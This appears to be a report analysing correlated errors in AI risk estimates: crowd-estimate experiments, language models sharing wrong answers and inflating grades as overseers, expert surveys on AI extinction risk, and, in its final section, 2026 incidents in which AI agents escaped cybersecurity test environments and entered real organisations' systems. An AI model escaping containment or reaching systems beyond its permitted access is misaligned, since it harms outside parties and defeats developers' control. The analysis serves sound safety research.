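
The programmers worked separately, but their errors still coincided. Risk assessors at different companies are less isolated, since they read each other's reports and may know each other's estimates. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how knowing other people's estimates affects a group. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve. Each group answered six factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and gave five successive estimates for each.

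For two questions, the students learned nothing about the others' answers between rounds. For another two they saw the group's average, and for another two they saw everyone's earlier estimates. The order of questions and conditions was random. Students could not talk to each other, and they earned money for estimates close to the truth but nothing for agreeing, so any remaining influence was very mild.

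The participants' first estimates, made before anyone had seen another answer, already contained a shared error. Guesses about such quantities spread over several orders of magnitude, so Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean as the group's answer. It was too low on all six questions, by 12 to 55 percent. For example, the border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 kilometres long, and the group's answer was 338. Averaging over 144 people cancels most of the private noise, so the remaining error was mainly a common tendency to guess low.

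After students saw others' answers, their estimates varied much less, but the error of the group's answer did not fall significantly. In the control condition, neither changed much. The small improvement was greatest where students saw the group's average, and was partly due to luck. That average was an arithmetic mean, which a few huge guesses had pushed far above the truth, so students who had guessed low and moved towards it often moved in the right direction.

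Individual students did benefit, because when estimates converge and their mean stays the same, they must on average move closer to the truth. But Lorenz and colleagues also found that the truth more often lay near the edge of the range of estimates or outside the bulk of them, and that the students became more confident although the group had hardly become more accurate.

If five AI developers shared their estimates and each moved halfway to the group's average, their errors would become more correlated. With a margin of 1, a standard deviation of 1 for the total error and an initial ρ of 0.5, ρ would rise to 0.82. The chance that at least one developer wrongly proceeds would fall from 41 to 23 percent, because the most optimistic estimate would become less extreme. The chance that their average is wrong would remain at 10 percent. Sharing estimates therefore reduces the unilateralist's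 curse but leaves the shared bias unchanged, and a regulator who saw only the final estimates might mistake the closer agreement for better knowledge.

Later work has qualified the result without overturning it. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced it in a simple mathematical model and argued that whether social influence is good or bad depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups tended to do better with unequal influence among members when most first guesses were low and a few were enormous, and with equal influence when the first guesses were closer to a normal distribution.

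The explanation is that a few absurd guesses can move a plain average a long way, and giving extra weight to one person, who is unlikely to be one of the absurd guessers, pulls it back. This advantage should be smaller for estimates in log-odds, where extreme guesses move the average less. It also depends on who has the influence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that biased groups cluster more tightly around the wrong value after they interact, and proposes focusing on the people who resist changing their minds. That could help if those people know more than the rest, but among AI developers the most stubborn company could just as well be the most optimistic.

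### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The language models that developers use to check other models could also err together. Language models have also revived interest in N-version programming. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program now that models write them cheaply. Whether the versions fail independently depends on how much the models differ in their reasoning, and models from competing companies could well resemble each other more than Knight and Leveson's students did.

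*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* contains the largest test. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, but pairs of these models agreed 60 percent of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to nine wrong options per question, the random rate was 12.7 percent and the actual rate was 42.3 percent.

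The researchers then used regression to separate possible causes. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60 percent of their joint errors. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 74 percent. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their deviations from human ratings also correlated strongly with one another, though the human ratings were not necessarily right.

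Random choice among wrong answers understates how often even unconnected people would tend to make the same mistake, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23 percent of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 percent, which suggests that some questions had an especially tempting wrong answer and others did not. In a vote, a wrong answer that every model picks is a shared error whether the cause lies in the question or in the models' training.

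*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote among more recent models. When models failed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

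None of these agreement rates is a value of ρ, because they cover only the questions on which both models err and don't measure how often that happens. If two models are each wrong on a fifth of questions, and they err independently, both are wrong on 4 percent of questions. They could give the same wrong answer to all of those questions, for an agreement rate of 100 percent, even though one model's failure would not make the other's more likely.

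Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers all questions and allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{actual}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}.$$

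Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of questions with ten options. By chance, they would both be right on 64 percent and choose the same wrong answer on another 0.4 percent. If they actually give the same answer on 90 percent, κ is 0.72. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of κ also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

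Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate groups had clearly higher values of κ. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and the researchers could not show what causes it. They warn that using different architectures may not be enough to restore diversity. Both their study and the leaderboard study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, but the Colombian test is some evidence that newer models still share mistakes.

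Correlated errors can also inflate marks when one model grades another, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent. On a parallel multiple-choice test, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. Across nine graders, models more similar to the grader tended to get higher marks even after Goel and colleagues controlled for true accuracy. If companies grade safety tests this way, the grader will tend to pass a system where the two share a weakness.

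### Correlated errors in forecasts

Probabilities for real events are closer to risk estimates than multiple-choice answers are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. He defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. The models might have learned some outcomes during training, so he also calculated the correlation without the 27 percent of questions that all three had answered correctly and with near certainty, and it was 0.78.

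This looks like a direct measurement of ρ, but the baseline is not zero, because both errors include the luck in the outcome, as they did in the economic forecasts. Consider questions on which the true chance is either 20 or 80 percent. Two forecasters know the true chance, and each then adds or subtracts 20 points at random, independently of the other. The luck in the outcome has variance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and each forecaster's private noise has variance 0.04. Their errors, measured as Spiro measures them, have a correlation of

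$$\frac{0.16}{0.16+0.04} = 0.8,$$

although the forecasters share no bias at all. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore compatible with a low ρ as well as a high one. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, citing earlier research, but the contrast means little unless those figures come from similar questions and the same definition of error.

His evidence of a mean bias is better, because luck tends to cancel out over hundreds of questions. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. A user who switched from one company's model to another's would not have avoided this error.

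Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had passed to human forecasters. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and measured how the Metaculus community's forecasts changed between the start of that month and the following February. The forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts should when news arrives. After accounting for that movement, Spiro estimated that the community had closed 2 percent of its gap to the models' forecasts, though the data were compatible with anything from −3 to 7 percent.

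Spiro detected no influence, but he calculates that the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The forecasters were also unusually skilled, and the models he used did not yet exist in February 2023, so people could at most have consulted earlier ones. A comparison by topic suggested that human forecasters had made similar errors before ChatGPT appeared, which would mean that models had learned human mistakes. But that comparison covers only five topics, and the change in resemblance after ChatGPT appeared could easily have arisen by chance.

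### What 241 models answer about existential risk

Julian Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk, although there is no known answer to compare the models' estimates with. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. He used the exact wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and averaged the answers.

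| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90 percent of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

In log-odds, the middle range of the models' estimates implies a standard deviation of about 0.5. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points among those released on or after 5 March 2026 and 5.5 among those released earlier, while the typical estimate stayed about the same. Some of the agreement comes from averaging each model's answers over five runs. The reliability figures Kauk reports imply that single answers would have had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, still far below the researchers' 23.

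More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0 percent for a typical model in the cheapest group to 13.2 percent in the most expensive. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers. More reasoning hardly changed the estimate but raised the upper end of the plausible range that models gave. In 88 percent of answers, models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

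The narrow spread is no evidence that 10 percent is right, because the models could have given the same answers if the true risk were 1 or 50 percent. Their agreement may come from shared training texts, which could include the survey question and its published results. Eighteen percent of their explanations mention surveys, experts or similar human sources. Extra reasoning barely changes the estimate, which also fits the idea that the models recall a familiar figure, though it could equally mean that a little reasoning is enough.

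Kauk also leaves open the possibility that capable models have begun to understand their own abilities and base their estimates partly on this knowledge. The higher estimates from more expensive models would fit this explanation, but he does not claim that they show it. He proposes to test whether the estimates follow measured capabilities, and whether they persist in models that never saw published estimates during training. If such a model still answered 10 percent, its agreement with the others would be more informative. For now, the 241 models may amount to very few independent judges, and Kauk warns that they could convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

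Developers that relied on such models would become more alike, but whether this made releases more dangerous would depend on the models' own error. To see this, let each of five developers average its own estimate with a figure from a model, in log-odds, and assume for simplicity that every model gives the same figure. The developers' own errors have a shared and a private variance of 0.5 each, and the margin is 1. (Kauk's question concerns AI as a whole, so a real developer would have to ask about its own release.)

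| What each developer uses | ρ | At least one of five wrongly proceeds | Their average wrongly favours release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own estimate | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Half a model's figure, with a separate error of variance 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Half a model's figure, with the same shared error as the developers | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Half a model's figure, with a separate error of variance 0.5 that is optimistic by 1 on average | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

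In the second row, the models add new information, and everything improves even though ρ rises. In the third, the models have only learned the developers' shared mistakes, so they remove very little besides private noise. The last row has the same ρ as the second but is worse than using no model, because every developer takes over half of the models' optimism. An average optimism of 1 would mean that models estimate a 23 percent risk as 10 percent.

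In each of the last three rows, the standard deviation of the developers' private noise is half its original value. An outsider would therefore see the developers' disagreement narrow by the same amount whether the models had made them safer or more dangerous. None of these experiments measured how much weight companies give to a model's risk estimate. A company could make that possible to measure by recording its own estimate before it consults a model, because afterwards nobody can separate its own judgment from the model's influence.

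## What surveys and resolved forecasts show about errors on AI

AI researchers, forecasters and risk specialists have estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Unlike the experiments with missile software and general-knowledge questions, these estimates are about AI risk itself. But nobody knows the true risk, so the spread of estimates within a group can reveal only private noise, not shared bias. Forecasts of AI progress are less closely related to danger, but some have resolved, so we can compare them with what happened and see shared errors.

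### How widely AI researchers disagree

The question Kauk later put to language models comes from the largest survey of AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they invited people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, took part. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views. Only a tenth of the participants said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI.

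Each participant received one of three questions about extinction.

| Probability of… | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| the same outcome, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| the first outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

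In a preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the middle half of the answers to the first question covered 19 percentage points. That would fit a range from 1 to 20 percent, which is 3.2 units wide in log-odds. If the answers followed a normal distribution on that scale, their standard deviation would be about 2.4, nearly five times that of the language models. This figure is rough because people tend to answer in round numbers and some answered zero, which has no log-odds.

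Suppose five developers' estimates of a release's risk varied as much as the researchers' estimates. If the true risk were 5 percent, the acceptable limit were 1 percent and the developers had no shared bias, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one would wrongly proceed. Halving the standard deviation of their estimates would reduce that chance to 36 percent. The chance of a wrongful release therefore depends on how much of the researchers' disagreement would carry over to developers.

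The survey asked about all future AI, so two researchers could differ because they imagined different technologies, or because only one expected governments to step in. Developers who assess a single finished system have fewer such things to disagree about, so some of the survey's disagreement would surely not appear among them.

### Wording and definitions

Differences between the mean answers to the three questions account for less than 1 percent of the total variance, and the rest is variation among people who answered the same question. Wording still shifted the group averages. Losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second question should have produced lower estimates than the first. Its mean was instead higher, by 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

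Participants also estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and gave an average of 9 percent to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The same people had given averages of 14 to 19 percent to extinction or disempowerment when asked about that outcome alone.

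Everyone who reads the same survey question shares any error its wording causes, and that error could be very large. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

Experts may react less strongly. Grace and colleagues point to their expertise and training in numbers, and found that the participants who had thought most about AI risk gave higher estimates. The study was part of a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. In a comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that tournament participants were probably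 less susceptible than the public. A commenter replied that even an effect of three orders of magnitude, rather than six, would transform the estimates. If a regulator gave every developer the same form, the form itself could bias all their answers equally.

Definitions can also create disagreement between people who expect the same future. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democratic institutions. Assuming no new safeguards from organisations or governments, the experts put the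 chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent on average. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent.

Earlier tournaments produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030, but Saeri and colleagues note that one tournament counted only events with at least 800 million deaths. Their own financial threshold is much easier to reach, though they raised it from the 10 billion dollars used in pilot tests because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

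Suppose two experts both believe that AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 billion dollars and a 0.3 percent chance of killing a million people. If one answers with the money in mind and the other with the deaths, their answers will differ by 4.1 in log-odds, even though they agree on both probabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm in this way. Anyone who treated this difference as private noise would greatly overestimate the unilateralist's curse.

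### Superforecasters and specialists

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, whose track record covers only questions that resolve within about two years. Grace and colleagues list the groups' median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

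| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval | Median in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% | −5.6 |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% | −3.9 |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% | −3.5 |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% | −3.0 |

Comparing groups can reveal shared errors that the spread within a group does not show. The median of a large group has little private noise, so if two such medians differ, at least one group must share an error. The medians for superforecasters and AI experts differ by 2.1 in log-odds. Taken at face value, this means that one of them is wrong by at least 1.05. We can't tell which from the gap alone, and both could be wrong in the same direction by more. The intervals for these two groups overlap slightly, so small samples may explain part of the gap. The intervals for superforecasters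 and for the nuclear and biorisk experts do not overlap.

For AI developers, such an error could be shared or private. If all the companies hired from the same community, that community's error would be part of the shared bias, *B*. If one company hired from the more worried group and another from the less worried one, the difference between the groups would be private noise, even if everyone within each company agreed.

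The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to a commenter who quotes the tournament report, 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long been concerned with existential risk. Another commenter notes that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

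Selection can have large effects on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as Grace and colleagues to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer lay between 40 and 60 percent. The midpoint of that range is 2.9 above the AI researchers' median in log-odds. The audience had chosen to attend, but the survey also took place more than two years after theirs and used slightly different wording, so selection does not account for the whole difference.

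Knowledge could be another cause. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were the least worried. Learning about the arguments may correct a mistake, or people who are already worried may read more about them. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, however, 55 percent of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

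The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Passing noise cannot easily explain this pattern, which looks like a lasting difference between people, such as a general belief that the world is fragile. It could also reflect how they use numbers. Someone who writes "1 percent" for anything very unlikely will give higher estimates for every disaster than someone who writes "0.001 percent".

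A lasting private error of either kind does as much damage on any single release as a passing one. It is worse in one respect over many releases, because the same company will keep being the most optimistic.

### Discussion changed few minds

The organisers designed the tournament to test whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and paid them for doing so. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement partly blame the format. They were writing to a team of mostly anonymous strangers, and one recalls that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Others mention fatigue and loyalty to their own side.

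The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work out together why they disagreed. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The odds differ by a factor of about 200. The two sides looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. This is a more promising use of discussion than exchanging estimates, because an answer could reveal a shared error.

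Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues report that after three rounds, typical expectations of harm were quite similar, but the experts still diverged sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. For dangerous capabilities, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average was 16.9 to 26.4 percent, and between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, so individual answers must have had a standard deviation of roughly 14 to 31 percentage points. The standard deviation was 23 points among the AI researchers, who answered a different question and had not discussed their answers.

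The experts agreed more readily on other questions. When the median rating of an actor's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", they reached consensus 81 percent of the time.

The students in Zurich, by contrast, moved closer together as soon as they saw one another's guesses. They had no settled opinion on the length of the Swiss border, whereas many experts have held and defended a view on AI for years. Estimates that hardly move are less likely to end in a cascade, which is good for AI developers, but talking alone may not bring the most optimistic developer into agreement with the others. A binding vote or average works even if nobody changes their mind.

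### Forecasts that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress on four prominent measures. Three are standard tests for language models: MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

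| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.0 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 1.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.4 |
| *Average* | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.2 |

One surprise would prove little, because events with a 10 percent probability sometimes happen. The four results were far from independent, because better language models raise scores on several tests at once. If they had been independent and the forecasters' probabilities were right, all four would occur together about once in 32,000 times for superforecasters and once in 500 for experts. At the other extreme, if a single breakthrough decided all four, they could occur together as often as the least likely of them, which is 2.3 percent of the time for superforecasters and 8.6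 percent for experts. The evidence of a shared error is therefore somewhere between suggestive and overwhelming for superforecasters, and weaker for experts.

These are figures for whole groups, so private noise cannot account for much of the miss. The superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than the experts on all four results, by between 1.0 and 1.5 in log-odds, and on extinction from AI, by 2.1. This is some evidence that the superforecasters underestimate the risk for the same reason that they underestimated the progress, and that the experts are closer to the truth on both, but the other resolved questions weaken it.

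Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars per kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted 4.50 and experts 3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

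Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Anyone studying AI developers needs the mean error for AI alone, and four results with a common cause are hardly enough to estimate it. Averaging the errors over both fields would make the forecasts look well balanced, because the underestimates of progress in AI would partly cancel the overestimates in climate technology, leaving a small mean bias with a large variance τ².

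The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation of individual accuracy, which corresponds to beating five out of six participants. Private noise must therefore have been a considerable part of each person's error. The remaining error was still large enough that the median did not clearly beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, though the rule had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

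### Expectations that moved together

Revised forecasts are weaker evidence of error than outcomes are, because the new forecast may also be wrong. But if a whole group changes its forecast, its members shared an error in at least one of the two, though perhaps only because the evidence they needed did not exist yet.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better than people. As a group, the researchers gave this a 50 percent chance by 2061 in the first survey, by 2060 in the second, and by 2047 in the third, fourteen months later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Individual forecasts remained as scattered as before, so measuring only disagreement would have revealed almost nothing of the 13-year shift. The median Metaculus forecast for general AI also moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

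Researchers may also have overestimated the pace of AI progress. For 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, later respondents gave a later date. The expected year for the automation of every human job moved from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, and then to 2116. If the later answers are more accurate, researchers in 2016 expected AI to master many narrow tasks too early, and researchers in 2022 expected the automation of all jobs too late. The direction of a shared error can apparently change within a few years, even in the same profession.

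The wording of the question also affects forecasts. In 2023 some researchers named the year in which machines would have a 50 percent chance of reaching this level, and others gave the probability for fixed years. The first method put the date 17 years away and the second 34, a difference larger than the revision that followed ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues gave both methods equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

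While these dates moved back and forth, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in all three surveys. The researchers may have had good reasons to keep it there, or they may have written 5 percent out of habit to mean "unlikely but possible". In that case, the median could stay the same even if the real danger changed.

### Does accuracy favour either side on long-run risk?

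Accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions gives others little basis for choosing whose estimates of long-run danger to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on those questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

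This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the accuracy score covers climate technology and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Someone could have excellent judgment about AI and still get an ordinary score. According to a passage quoted by a commenter, the tournament report also found that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If the two sides expect much the same in the short run, short-run results can't show which side is right. They would then disagree about what follows from the same facts, such as whether very capable systems would pursue goals of their own.

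Other ways of identifying the better judges give conflicting results. Participants who were good at predicting others' views gave lower estimates for every kind of extinction. This skill may indicate good judgment, but someone can know what others believe and still share their mistakes. A commenter notes that several forecasters and groups with outstanding records in another competition gave higher estimates for AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster, though he admits that they are few and belong to overlapping communities.

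The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

### From forecasters to developers

An error about capability can lead to an error about danger. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a system has some dangerous ability at 10 percent when 25 percent would be right, roughly the difference between superforecasters and experts on the four AI results. If the developer correctly puts the chance that the safeguards fail at 10 percent, it estimates a risk of 1 percent instead of 2.5. This is an error of −0.9 in log-odds, enough to make a system that exceeds a 1 percent risk limit appear to meet it. If the developer had also overestimated the chance that the safeguards fail, at 25 percent instead of 10, the two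 errors would have cancelled out. None of the resolved questions above tested judgments about safeguards.

A developer deciding on a release can also examine the finished system, whereas the forecasters of 2022 had to imagine the systems of 2025. Errors about the speed of progress matter more for earlier decisions, such as whether to start work on a safeguard that takes two years to build. If every company expects a dangerous ability in 2030 and it arrives in 2027, none of them will be ready.

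Most participants in these surveys do not decide on releases, and the people who do may differ from them systematically. If estimates of the risk are centred on the truth with the AI researchers' standard deviation of 2.4 in log-odds, and only people who underestimate the risk build advanced AI, the builders will be too optimistic by 1.9 on average. A builder with that average error would put a 5 percent risk at 0.8 percent. Some of the spread among researchers is not error, so the 1.9 figure is probably too high.

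Public statements from inside the companies suggest less uniform optimism. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers assign odds of 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far more, to a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that both companies were gambling with people's lives. TechSpot reports that within hours a colleague of his put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. By comparison, the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5 percent, with no time limit.

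According to Fortune (2026), Coxon thinks that OpenAI's staff have not really absorbed what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but feel compelled to race because they trust no rival to be as responsible as they are. If he is right, OpenAI's estimate of the risk is too low in a way that Anthropic's is not, and this difference would be private noise. Anthropic's problem would be a higher limit *L* on the risk it accepts. A vote among developers could correct OpenAI's low estimate, but it would not correct Anthropic's high limit if the other companies had raised theirs for the same reason.

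This is the view of one man who had just left in protest, and people who speak out are not a random sample of their colleagues. Employees who see little danger have less reason to write about it, and those who see great danger may already have left. A company's decision also need not follow its staff's beliefs, since the people who approve a release may be more optimistic than those who built the system.

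## What developers' own risk judgments and decisions show

Companies rarely publish the risk estimate behind a decision, so outsiders have to infer it from what the companies did. In 2026, four large developers found that their AI agents had reached outside systems during safety tests, which could reveal a shared error. That September, the leaders of some of the same companies disagreed in public about whether the industry should slow down, which could reveal private differences in how they judge risk.

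### What each company assumed about containment

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computer systems. In the usual exercise, called "capture the flag", the model must find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. Developers often switch off some of the normal safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so the test is safe only if the model can't attack anything real. Starting such a test is itself a small decision to go ahead that depends on an estimate of the risk to outsiders.

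On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs ended with a Claude model inside the real systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several developers. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case with Irregular on 4 August. Meta followed a day later, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in September Google confirmed three incidents from May, also in a test by Irregular.

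| Developer | Who ran the test | Assumption about containment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face case) | OpenAI | Its own isolation would hold | Models combined unknown flaws to get out |
| Anthropic | Irregular | No internet access | Access was open |
| OpenAI | Irregular | No internet access | Access was open |
| Meta | Irregular | No internet access | Access was open |
| Google | Irregular | No internet access | Access was open |
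| OpenAI and an unnamed second developer | UK AI Security Institute | Models would stay within the simulated networks | Internet access was on by design, and some models used outside services |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested and validated the environment, but the models found weaknesses that nobody knew about. One internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Part of this error was therefore that OpenAI failed to pool the evidence it had internally.

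The British institute's test failed in another way. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had told them which networks to attack but not how they could use the rest of the internet. It counted 19 events outside the intended limits, two by an OpenAI model and 17 by models from the second developer.

### One error or several

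The four cases with Irregular look like a purely shared error. Four competitors held the same false belief about their tests at about the same time because they relied on the same contractor. Suppose each company set up its own test and had an independent 5 percent chance of leaving it open to the internet. All four tests would be open about once in 160,000 times. If one contractor with the same 5 percent chance of error set up every test, all four would be open one time in 20. The four disclosures therefore count as roughly one observation of a shared error, not four independent signs that developers are careless.

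The companies' accounts do not fully agree on what the error was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the issue to a single test scenario, where a fictional company's name happened to match a real web domain. Different developers' models attacked that domain because they took it for part of the exercise. But Anthropic describes three scenarios, and the matching name explains only one. In the other two, the models reached outside organisations by other routes. Open internet access explains all three, so it seems most natural to count the access as one broad mistake and the name as a narrow one that made it worse.

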